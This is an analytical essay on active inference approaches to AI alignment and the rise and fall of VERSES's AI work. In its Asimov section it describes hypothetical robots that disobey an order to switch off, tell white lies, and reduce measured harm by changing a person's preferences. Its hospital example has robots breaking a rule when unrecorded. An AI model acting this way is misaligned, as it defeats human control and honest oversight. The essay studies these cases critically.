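Most of the agents described so far began with a fixed list of hidden states and learned, at most, the numbers that connect them. In structure learning, an agent also has to discover which hidden variables exist and which affect which. Suppose a robot in a new house notices that the kettle usually comes on soon after the hall light, and that there are muddy shoes by the door. The light might switch on the kettle, or someone might come home and use both. The second explanation needs an extra hidden variable for whether someone has come home, but it also explains the shoes.

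The agent scores a structure by how well it predicts the data, d:

ln P(d) = accuracy − complexity

This is the same trade-off as in variational free energy. An extra variable is worth adding only if it improves accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

The search is difficult because there are so many candidate networks. Three variables can form 25 different causal networks without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. Da Costa and colleagues propose narrowing the search with "core knowledge" of the kind that human infants have, such as that agents, unlike objects, can affect each other at a distance. So if a baby's crying brings its father from the next room, at least one of them must be an agent.

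To learn another person's model, the machine would watch what she sees and does, assume she acts to minimise expected free energy (or some other objective), and infer a model that would produce those actions. This is much easier if the machine can assume she is like itself. Researchers in computational psychiatry do something similar when they compare models of a patient's choices and pick the one that fits best. But Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built structure learning agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own.

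### Asimov's First Law as a formula

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Da Costa and colleagues use the laws only to show how a designer might write such a constraint, and don't consider them a practical solution to alignment.

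They first define a person's well-being as the log evidence for her own generative model:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data available to her, so harm is the same thing as surprise. The robot then chooses actions that minimise an expected free energy in which the only outcome that matters is her harm, h:

G = KL[p(h|a,d) ‖ p(h|d)] + E[−ln p(o|h,d)] = risk + ambiguity

In this formula, d is the robot's data, a its action and o what it observes. The first distribution, p(h|a,d), is the harm the robot predicts she will suffer if it takes the action. The second, p(h|d), is the harm it prefers her to suffer, and the designer makes the robot care about her by setting this distribution. The ambiguity term gives the robot a reason to find out how she is, but it would do so even if the robot preferred her to be harmed.

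For example, a robot hears an old man fall. It estimates the probability that he will suffer little harm as 0.95 if it calls a neighbour and 0.60 if it does nothing. It can see how he is, so ambiguity is zero.

| Preferred probability of low harm | G if it calls | G if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 4.18 | 2.09 |

Only the first robot favours calling. All three understand the man equally well and minimise the same formula.

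Da Costa and colleagues say that minimising G makes an agent cautious, because it avoids outcomes that its preferred distribution makes improbable. Its caution also depends on how the designer shapes that distribution. They suggest, among other options, letting the preferred probability fall exponentially as harm (h) rises, for example in proportion to e^(−h). An agent with this distribution might have to choose between a plan that certainly causes 2 nats of harm and a gamble that causes either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The average harm is the same, but the gamble's outcome is more uncertain, so its G is 0.69 lower and the agent would choose it. If the designer uses e^(−h²) instead, G is 4 for the certain plan and 7.31 for the gamble, leaving out a constant, so the agent would choose the certain plan.

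### What counts as harm

The definition of harm causes a more basic problem. Suppose a widow's children rarely visit, and she puts the probability of a visit tonight at 0.02. If her son turns up, her surprise is 3.91 nats, compared with 0.02 nats for another evening alone. A robot that used her forecasts would count the visit as harmful. If it instead used her preferences, and these assigned a visit a probability of 0.9, her surprise would be 0.11 nats for the visit and 2.30 for the evening alone. The definition therefore works only if the robot can separate what she wants from what she predicts. Da Costa and colleagues merge the two when they write that in active inference "expectations are preferences".

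Even a robot that used her preferences to measure harm to her could reduce that harm by changing her preferences. If it persuaded her to stop wanting visits, her evenings alone would no longer count as harm.

The other two laws are supposed to follow from the first. Disobedience surprises people, so the robot would learn to obey, and it can't protect anyone if it is broken, so it would learn to protect itself. But deriving the laws this way loses Asimov's ranking of obedience above self-protection. Suppose a woman orders her robot to switch itself off. If disobeying would cause her 3 nats of surprise, but the robot expects to spare her 10 nats over the coming week by staying on, it would disobey. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that such robots would sometimes act against explicit orders for people's own good, and might tell white lies. They suggest that designers may need to limit what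 the robots can do until they understand people well enough.

Safron and colleagues (2022), in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, put more hope in how a machine's character develops. As an agent repeatedly chooses actions and learns preferences, they expect it to form "value cores", which are fairly stable states that it keeps returning to in imagination and action. They argue that intelligence and values are "entangled (rather than orthogonal)" in active inference agents, which could help avoid highly intelligent machines with values incompatible with ours. But stability would protect bad self-reinforcing values, such as a miser's love of money, just as well as good ones. Entanglement also doesn't favour human values unless something in the machine's development does.

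### Understanding someone and caring about her

A robot cook has to do three things to serve a guest who hates coriander well: represent her taste, with a variable for whether she likes coriander; infer correctly that she doesn't; and give her taste some weight when it cooks. A prankster who wants to spoil her dinner also needs to do the first two. A kind cook who does the first and third but wrongly infers that she loves coriander will spoil her dinner by accident.

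Da Costa and colleagues call an agent "empathetic" if it models other agents' mental states, and they warn that this does not guarantee benevolence. Albarracin and colleagues use the word for the concern that λ measures. They also describe others' preferences as hidden variables for an agent to infer. However, researchers supplied the information about preferences in both their experiments and the tests with the red and purple agents, so neither shows whether an active inference agent can learn what a person wants.

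### Two explanations for one button

Observing behavior alone may not be enough to learn preferences, as the robots at the gate showed. Once the rice robot was 94.1% sure that the labels were right, it pressed "open" 82.5% of the time. A robot that preferred low water and was 94.1% sure that the labels were reversed would do the same. If the robot never saw the result and so never changed its beliefs, an observer who thought the two explanations equally likely would still think so after a thousand presses.

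The observer also can't tell how strongly the robot prefers high water, because a robot with only one clue and a preference of 0.962 instead of 0.9 would press "open" just as often, 82.5% of the time.

This matters to a helper who knows that the labels are right. The robot that prefers high water needs no help, while the one that prefers low water needs someone to tell it about the wiring. If the helper wrongly guesses that the second robot prefers high water and opens the gate for it, she floods the field it is trying to keep dry.

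Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They describe a person as a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for every reward function there is some planner that would produce that same behaviour.

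Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

A person who sensibly pursues what she wants behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants. The second description adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. In another simple description, the person wants to do exactly what she does, so none of her actions count as mistakes. A reasonable description is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay for chocolate.

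Da Costa and colleagues assume that people minimise expected free energy, which rules out the planner that gets everything backwards. The assumption still can't distinguish the two robots at the gate, because both minimise expected free energy correctly. They behave the same because one robot's beliefs and preferences are both the reverse of the other's.

### Telling the explanations apart

An observer could collect more varied data. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let an experimenter choose a series of environments, such as differently arranged mazes, to learn as much as possible about an agent's reward. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) At the gate, the experimenter could let the robots see the water. Suppose the labels are right, and each robot presses "open" twice and sees high water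 both times. The robot that prefers low water would then raise its probability that the labels are right from 0.059 to 0.835.

| Robot | Presses "open" before seeing the water | Presses "open" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers high water, trusted the labels | 0.825 | 0.853 |
| Prefers low water, distrusted the labels | 0.825 | 0.235 |

Their behaviour is now easy to tell apart, but this works only for agents that notice and correct their mistakes. Someone can take a useless vitamin for forty years without finding out. Varied data also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, which behaves like the sensible one in every environment.

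The observer could instead make assumptions about human psychology. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proposes jointly estimating an agent's reward, its beliefs about how the world works, and how the world actually works. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first learns a user's mistaken beliefs about what her actions do, then uses them to infer what she wants. In the paper's simulations, a standard method could not learn the reward from misguided behaviour when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but it succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. At the gate, an observer could ask the robot to raise the water for a visitor and see which button it pressed. If the observer could assume that the robot was trying to obey, its choice of button would show what it believed about the labels.

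Such methods need a fixed reference point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reward can be identified exactly if some policy is known to have an expected reward of zero in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far someone's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. They doubt that any simple model could fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour.

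The easiest way to learn what an agent prefers is often to ask. Da Costa and colleagues note that expected free energy gives an agent a reason to ask questions, since the answers reduce its uncertainty. If a robot answers truthfully 9 times in 10, one answer about which of two water levels it prefers changes even odds to 9 to 1. But an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that the speaker is honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

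These assumptions are reasonable in everyday life. A waiter who hears a customer order soup doesn't wonder whether she always asks for the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people understand each other fairly well, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and see "no reason for despair". A designer could give a machine similar assumptions, although the theorem shows that the machine can't derive them from behaviour, even with unlimited data.

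A machine also has to infer preferences that hold in new situations. A man who always orders vegetable lasagne may care about animals, or he may just like lasagne. Only the first explanation would help a robot choose what to cook him when there is no pasta. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether language models learn such underlying values or only surface preferences.

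### When people want different things

If a robot served both the farmer and the shepherd, it could understand each perfectly and still have to decide whose field to favour. Da Costa and colleagues extend the First Law to several people by giving the robot a preferred distribution over everyone's harm together. In the version they write out, the robot treats each person equally and independently:

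p(h₁, …, hₙ|d) = p(h₁|d) × … × p(hₙ|d)

They add that the choice of this distribution is a complex ethical and social question beyond the scope of their paper.

The shape of the curve, which determined earlier whether the robot would gamble with one man's safety, also affects how much it cares about fairness. Suppose one setting of the gate causes the shepherd 4 nats of harm and the farmer none, and another causes each of them 2. If preferred probabilities fall as e^(−h), where h is the harm to one person, the robot adds up the harms and is indifferent, since both totals are 4. If they fall as e^(−h²), it adds up the squares instead. The settings then score 16 and 8, and the robot chooses the second, which splits the harm equally.

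Measuring harm in nats gives the robot a common unit, but it favours people with rigid preferences. Someone whose preferences assign a probability of 0.6 to a quiet street suffers 0.92 nats when it is noisy, while someone who assigns it 0.99 suffers 4.61. A robot that adds up nats would favour the second person even if he was only fussier, and he would gain from becoming fussier still.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates what a value means from how much weight an agent gives it. For example, two travellers might both measure a trip's efficiency by how little time it takes, but disagree about whether to take the scenic route because they give efficiency different weights. By learning those weights, a machine could identify exactly how the travellers disagree, but not whose preference should prevail.

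*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its operator can still cause bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. It proposes aligning institutions along with AI systems. It also argues that utility functions and preference orderings make it hard to distinguish people's values from other signals. For instance, a smoker's purchases are poor evidence of what she values if she has been trying to quit for years. The objection also applies to active inference, because C can be read as either a utility function or a preference ordering.

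Da Costa and colleagues mention another possible route to alignment, in which agents settle into a free-energy equilibrium without modelling each other's minds. Their example is human gut bacteria, which mostly coexist well with their host. These bacteria can still kill the host if they get into the blood.

### Reading a machine's goals

The difficulty at the gate came from having to infer beliefs and preferences from behaviour. An engineer who could read the robot's C would not have to guess its preferences. *Active inference*, an April 2026 preprint on assessing agency in AI systems, extends this point to finding faults. It argues that if an active inference agent does something unexpected, the fault must lie in its beliefs, preferences or model, because the agent always minimises expected free energy.

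This helps people check machines, but it doesn't help a machine understand people, because nobody can read a person's C. The claim about faults is also too strong for large models, where the agent has to approximate. It may then choose badly because it stopped planning too soon, even if its beliefs and preferences are fine.

A readable list of preferences may also reveal little. The First Law robot's C would contain only a preference for people to suffer little harm, and everything else important would be in its learned model of what harms them. If that model classified a sedated patient as contented, an inspector who read only C would find nothing wrong. An agent that discovers its own hidden variables also doesn't label them in English. An inspector might learn that the agent strongly prefers variable 417 to be high, but then have to work out what that variable represents by watching when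 it changes. This brings back some of the original problem.

Da Costa and colleagues make interpretability one of four requirements for the models their agents would learn. The models must also be able to express any natural environment, be coarse enough for the agent to search through, and allow fast action and learning. They admit that expressiveness and searchability conflict. They want to build the models mostly from simple, readable parts, and warn that using neural networks to represent complicated dynamics would probably make the models harder to interpret.

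How far such models scale is uncertain. de Vries gives an example in which message passing replaces a sum of about a million terms with a far smaller calculation, but this works only because each variable connects directly to just a few others. Planning still takes a lot of computation because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million ten-step plans and a trillion twenty-step ones. In 2023, de Vries also said that changing a model's structure while a robot is operating was an unsolved research problem.

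Tests that focus on preferences are still small. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares four ways of specifying an agent's preferences, using groups of ten agents that move around a three-by-three grid. Research on learning the structure of a world has gone further. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM, an active inference system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps of play by modelling the objects on the screen. They also cite earlier agents, built on a related method, that learned simplified Atari games about as efficiently as people. Those agents searched a space of programs that was certain to contain the right explanation, because the researchers took that space from the code that generated the games, but a robot learning a person's preferences would have no such guarantee.

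## VERSES: from the roadmap to the end of its AI work

AXIOM came from VERSES, which funded the 2022 white paper. VERSES had money, a product to sell and many of the field's leading researchers. It was therefore better placed than anyone to find out whether active inference agents would cooperate with people outside a simulation, but it stopped its AI work in June 2026.

### Intrinsic safety

VERSES made its boldest safety claims on an undated web page, *R&D Overview*. The page lists "intrinsic safety" among the benefits of active inference and says that agents "maximize safety at all levels". It adds that the theory extends to groups of agents that share information, and that this "inherently promotes safer interactions" because the agents model each other and identify with the entities around them.

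But an agent can model someone without identifying with them. The page makes the same inference in its description of stage S3 of the roadmap, where agents can take human perspectives "and thus" act considerately towards people. In the 2026 empathy study, agents that could predict their partners still defected until the researchers raised λ.

The page also presents a "homeostatic objective" as an alternative to maximising reward. Homeostasis means keeping something within a steady range, as the body does with its temperature. But someone has to choose the range. A greenhouse controller that holds 30°C, for example, will suit melons but keep the greenhouse too hot for lettuces.

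In the white paper, Friston and colleagues are more careful. They write only that explicit models "may help" people find bias, and they call sympathetic and shared intelligence a "responsible and desirable path", which is a hope about where the research could lead. The web page presents what they hope for as a property the agents already have. Its disclaimer says that the roadmap may change and does not commit VERSES to any product, but it does not qualify the safety claims.

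VERSES had better support for another claim on the page, that people can audit agents whose models use explicit labels. Auditing could make unsafe behaviour easier to find, but it would not prevent it.

### A common language for rules

The white paper's first practical step was a communication standard, the part of the plan that its supporters finished. The IEEE, the engineers' association that also maintains the Wi-Fi standards, listed IEEE 2874-2025 among its new standards on 28 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The standard, which its working group called P2874 during development, defines a "Spatial Web" that connects devices, places, people and software.

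The specification has two main parts. Hyperspace Modelling Language (HSML) describes what something is and what it does, so IEEE Spectrum compares it to nouns and verbs. Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) is more like a grammar for exchanges between these things. According to StandICT.eu, a European site that tracks standards, the specification also covers credentials that control access to devices, places and data, and a contracting language that both people and machines can read.

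A hospital might use such a system to let a delivery robot call a lift:

1. The hospital publishes a description of the lift, including its location and a rule that only robots with a courier's credential may call it, and never during an emergency.
2. The robot sends a request with its credential, a digitally signed statement of what it may do.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature, the expiry date and whether there is an emergency.
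4. If everything is in order, the software sends the lift.

A common format would let a robot from any manufacturer read the rule, and the hospital could change it without asking each manufacturer to rewrite its software. *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, from knowledgegraph.tech, points out that most systems bury their rules in application code, whereas HSML states them openly alongside the things they govern. An inspector could then check what the robot was supposed to do.

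The lift rule works whether or not the robot accepts it, because the lift won't come without permission. But many rules aren't physically enforced. Suppose the hospital also tells robots to stay out of a ward while patients are asleep. Deliveries arrive on time 9 times in 10 if the robot goes through the ward, and 6 times in 10 if it goes around. The robot's prior preferences, C, give an on-time delivery a probability of 0.9. They may also give a probability of 0.99 to the hospital having no record of the robot breaking the rule.

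| The robot's preference about the rule | Breaches that the hospital records | Probability of going through the ward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | 0.58 |
| No record of a breach | All | 0.01 |
| No record of a breach | 1 in 10 | 0.54 |

All three robots have read and understood the rule. The first ignores it, and the third nearly does, because it wants to avoid the record rather than avoid waking the patients. So the standard can convey a norm to a machine accurately, but whether the machine follows it depends on locks, monitoring or the machine's preferences.

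The format also puts few limits on the rules. A hospital could use it to stop robots from bringing meals to patients who hadn't paid their bills. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* describes the future network as "ethically-aligned", but whether it is will depend on who writes the rules. According to mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE P2874* (2025), a catalogue entry for the 170-page draft, the draft's content is identical to that of a document the Spatial Web Foundation gave to the working group.

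### The letter to OpenAI

In December 2023, VERSES published an open letter to OpenAI's board as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. VERSES said it had found a path to artificial general intelligence and asked for help under OpenAI's charter. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building such intelligence before OpenAI does.

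To qualify, VERSES had to be both close to the goal and value-aligned. The white paper had given a timeframe of one year for stage S2, which it equates with artificial general intelligence. If that year began when the paper was published, S2 was due in the month the letter appeared. The claim to be value-aligned depended on an assumption also made on the research page, that an AI that understands people will care about them. OpenAI continued to build its own models.

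### What AXIOM could do

The strongest technical result from VERSES came a year and a half later. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that learns simple arcade games from the pixels on the screen. It does so with four connected models, each made up of clusters:

1. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
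3. The third holds a stock of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that any object can use.
4. The fourth predicts which motion comes next, and what reward, from the objects' types, the distances between them and the player's action.

When an observation fits no existing cluster well enough, AXIOM creates a new one. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge clusters in the fourth model. If AXIOM has missed the ball at three points along the bottom of the screen, merging can combine what it learned from each miss into a general rule that it loses points when the ball reaches the bottom. Without merging, its score in the game Gold fell from 190 to 45.

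AXIOM plans by minimising expected free energy, G, with the game's reward in the place of other preferences and a term for information gain. Heins and colleagues compared it with two agents that use neural networks, Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 and a system called BBF. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. These are the average total rewards in six of them:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | DreamerV3 | BBF |
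|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 | 122 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 | −37 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 | −48 |

AXIOM learned some games far faster than its rivals and used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but in their own figures it did worse than both in Drive and Cross.

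Removing curiosity raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity led the agent into informative situations where it lost points. A longer test might have given it time to recover them. Still, the result fits poorly with VERSES's claim on its research page that active inference agents resolve uncertainty "instead of maximizing reward". AXIOM's only goal was the reward each game supplied.

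The model did prove as legible as claimed. The researchers could plot where AXIOM predicted it would gain or lose points, and in one game the predicted losses clustered along the bottom edge, where the player misses the ball. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM classified them as new types and its score dipped. The researchers could see why, so they temporarily made it identify objects by shape alone, and its performance recovered. It would be hard to repair a large neural network so directly. But the games showed only single-coloured shapes on a plain screen, and the researchers had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. They name this as the main limitation of the work.

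### Checking the benchmark

On its research page, VERSES had promised results on Atari 100k, an established test. It then made its own variant, Atari 10k, which Baystreet.ca's *This Breakthrough AI Data Could be an Industry Game-Changer* describes as using a tenth of the data. For AXIOM, the researchers designed a new set of games, Gameworld 10k, with help from a language model. This made scientific sense, because simple games make it easier to isolate how an agent learns motion. But VERSES (2025) announced the result as a victory in the "'Gameworld 10k' Atari Challenge", while Heins and colleagues list Atari among the more complex domains they hope to reach.

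VERSES also hired or invited the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics to check its results. In *Verses’ AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on the same ten games and got nearly the same scores as VERSES had published, including 190 for AXIOM in Gold and −67 in Cross. DreamerV3 scored higher than AXIOM in Cross, Drive and Impact. The check is good evidence that the published scores were real, but it did not test AXIOM on games that VERSES had not designed.

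The check may also have been less independent than its title suggests. Its first page lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, while the VERSES press release places him at Soothsayer. One of these affiliations may be a mistake.

In the same release, VERSES claims that AXIOM learned 39 times faster than DreamerV3. Deshpande and colleagues found that AXIOM was only about twice as fast per step, averaging 0.47 seconds to DreamerV3's 1.03. The larger figure probably also reflects the number of steps, since VERSES says that AXIOM needed 3,175 steps to learn and DreamerV3 needed 24,207. At the speeds that Deshpande and colleagues measured, those steps would take 25 minutes and 414 minutes, so AXIOM would still learn more than 16 times faster.

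### Genius and stage S3

VERSES sold Genius, a platform that helps businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. VERSES reported that Genius beat DeepSeek R1, a language model, at the code-breaking game Mastermind. The game suits a Bayesian system because each guess should rule out as many codes as possible. In June 2025 the firm still looked forward to adding AXIOM to Genius.

Neither system has been shown to take a user's perspective, as stage S3 requires. AXIOM cannot represent another agent's beliefs and would treat an opponent as another moving shape. Under the white paper's definitions, AXIOM belongs near the bottom of the roadmap. Friston and colleagues give Bayesian reinforcement learning as an example of S0, describing it as the special case of active inference in which reward is the only outcome with a precise preference. AXIOM's curiosity moves it towards S1.

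Researchers at VERSES came closest to S3 with the red and purple agents that had to swap places on a small grid. The red agent represented its partner's beliefs, but the researchers supplied the partner's goals, and the partner was another program. A test of alignment between people and machines would need a person whose wishes the machine had to discover, and a choice in which serving those wishes required the machine to give up a goal of its own. Mastermind can't provide that test because the machine has to discover a code rather than a person's wishes, and Gameworld can't because the points go to the player.

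VERSES once planned a benchmark for groups of agents, which it believed would show the benefits of active inference for multi-agent systems, according to an announcement reposted as jotup.co's *VERSES Challenges AI Industry with Benchmark Tests*. Even a good result would only have shown teamwork between programs, which is easier to arrange than agreement with people because one designer can choose all the programs' goals.

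### The events of 2026

VERSES (2026) announced on 16 January that it would cut its workforce by about half to reduce costs and that some executives would defer their salaries. On 10 February the founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned from their posts and the board for what the firm called personal reasons. In VERSES's *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (2026), Scott promised to turn research into products and bring in revenue soon, beginning with financial services, but his plans did not include a network of people and machines.

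In April, VERSES (2026) licensed Genius, with access to AXIOM, to Prodigii, a business software firm. Prodigii was to pay $350,000 at the start and at least $125,000 a quarter for ten years. The minimum total was $5.35 million, or about half a million dollars a year, enough to pay only a few researchers.

Less than two months later, on 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it would stop AI research and development, citing its limited capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to earn revenue. It also accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer. The finance chief, James Christodoulou, resigned on 26 June, and Scott resigned four days later. On 9 July, VERSES (2026) reported these departures and described itself as a company that "previously developed" intelligent systems. It was still looking for financing or a deal, but gave no assurance that it could continue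 to operate.

### What a failed company is evidence of

The firm's explanation concerns money and timing, not whether active inference works. Young technology firms often fail even when their ideas are good. Suppose a firm like VERSES had a 0.7 probability of failing if its method could be scaled up to useful products, and 0.9 if it could not. Someone who began with even odds that the method could be scaled up should lower that probability only from 0.50 to 0.44 after the firm failed.

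The failure is even weaker evidence about alignment. Prodigii and its customers wanted forecasts and automated decisions, and how well a system provides those does not show whether it would come to share a person's goals. Even if Genius had been very profitable for VERSES, that would not have confirmed the white paper's step from shared models to shared goals.

The missed stage, S3, matters more. Counting from December 2022, it was due about eighteen months before VERSES stopped its AI work. The deadline for S4 has not passed, but VERSES, which set it, no longer has a research programme.

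The research can continue without VERSES. Thirteen of the white paper's twenty authors also listed a university or another research institute, AXIOM's code is public, and IEEE publishes the Spatial Web standard. But an experiment in which machines spend months learning what real people want would cost much more than simulations of birds and grid worlds, and it would need another sponsor.
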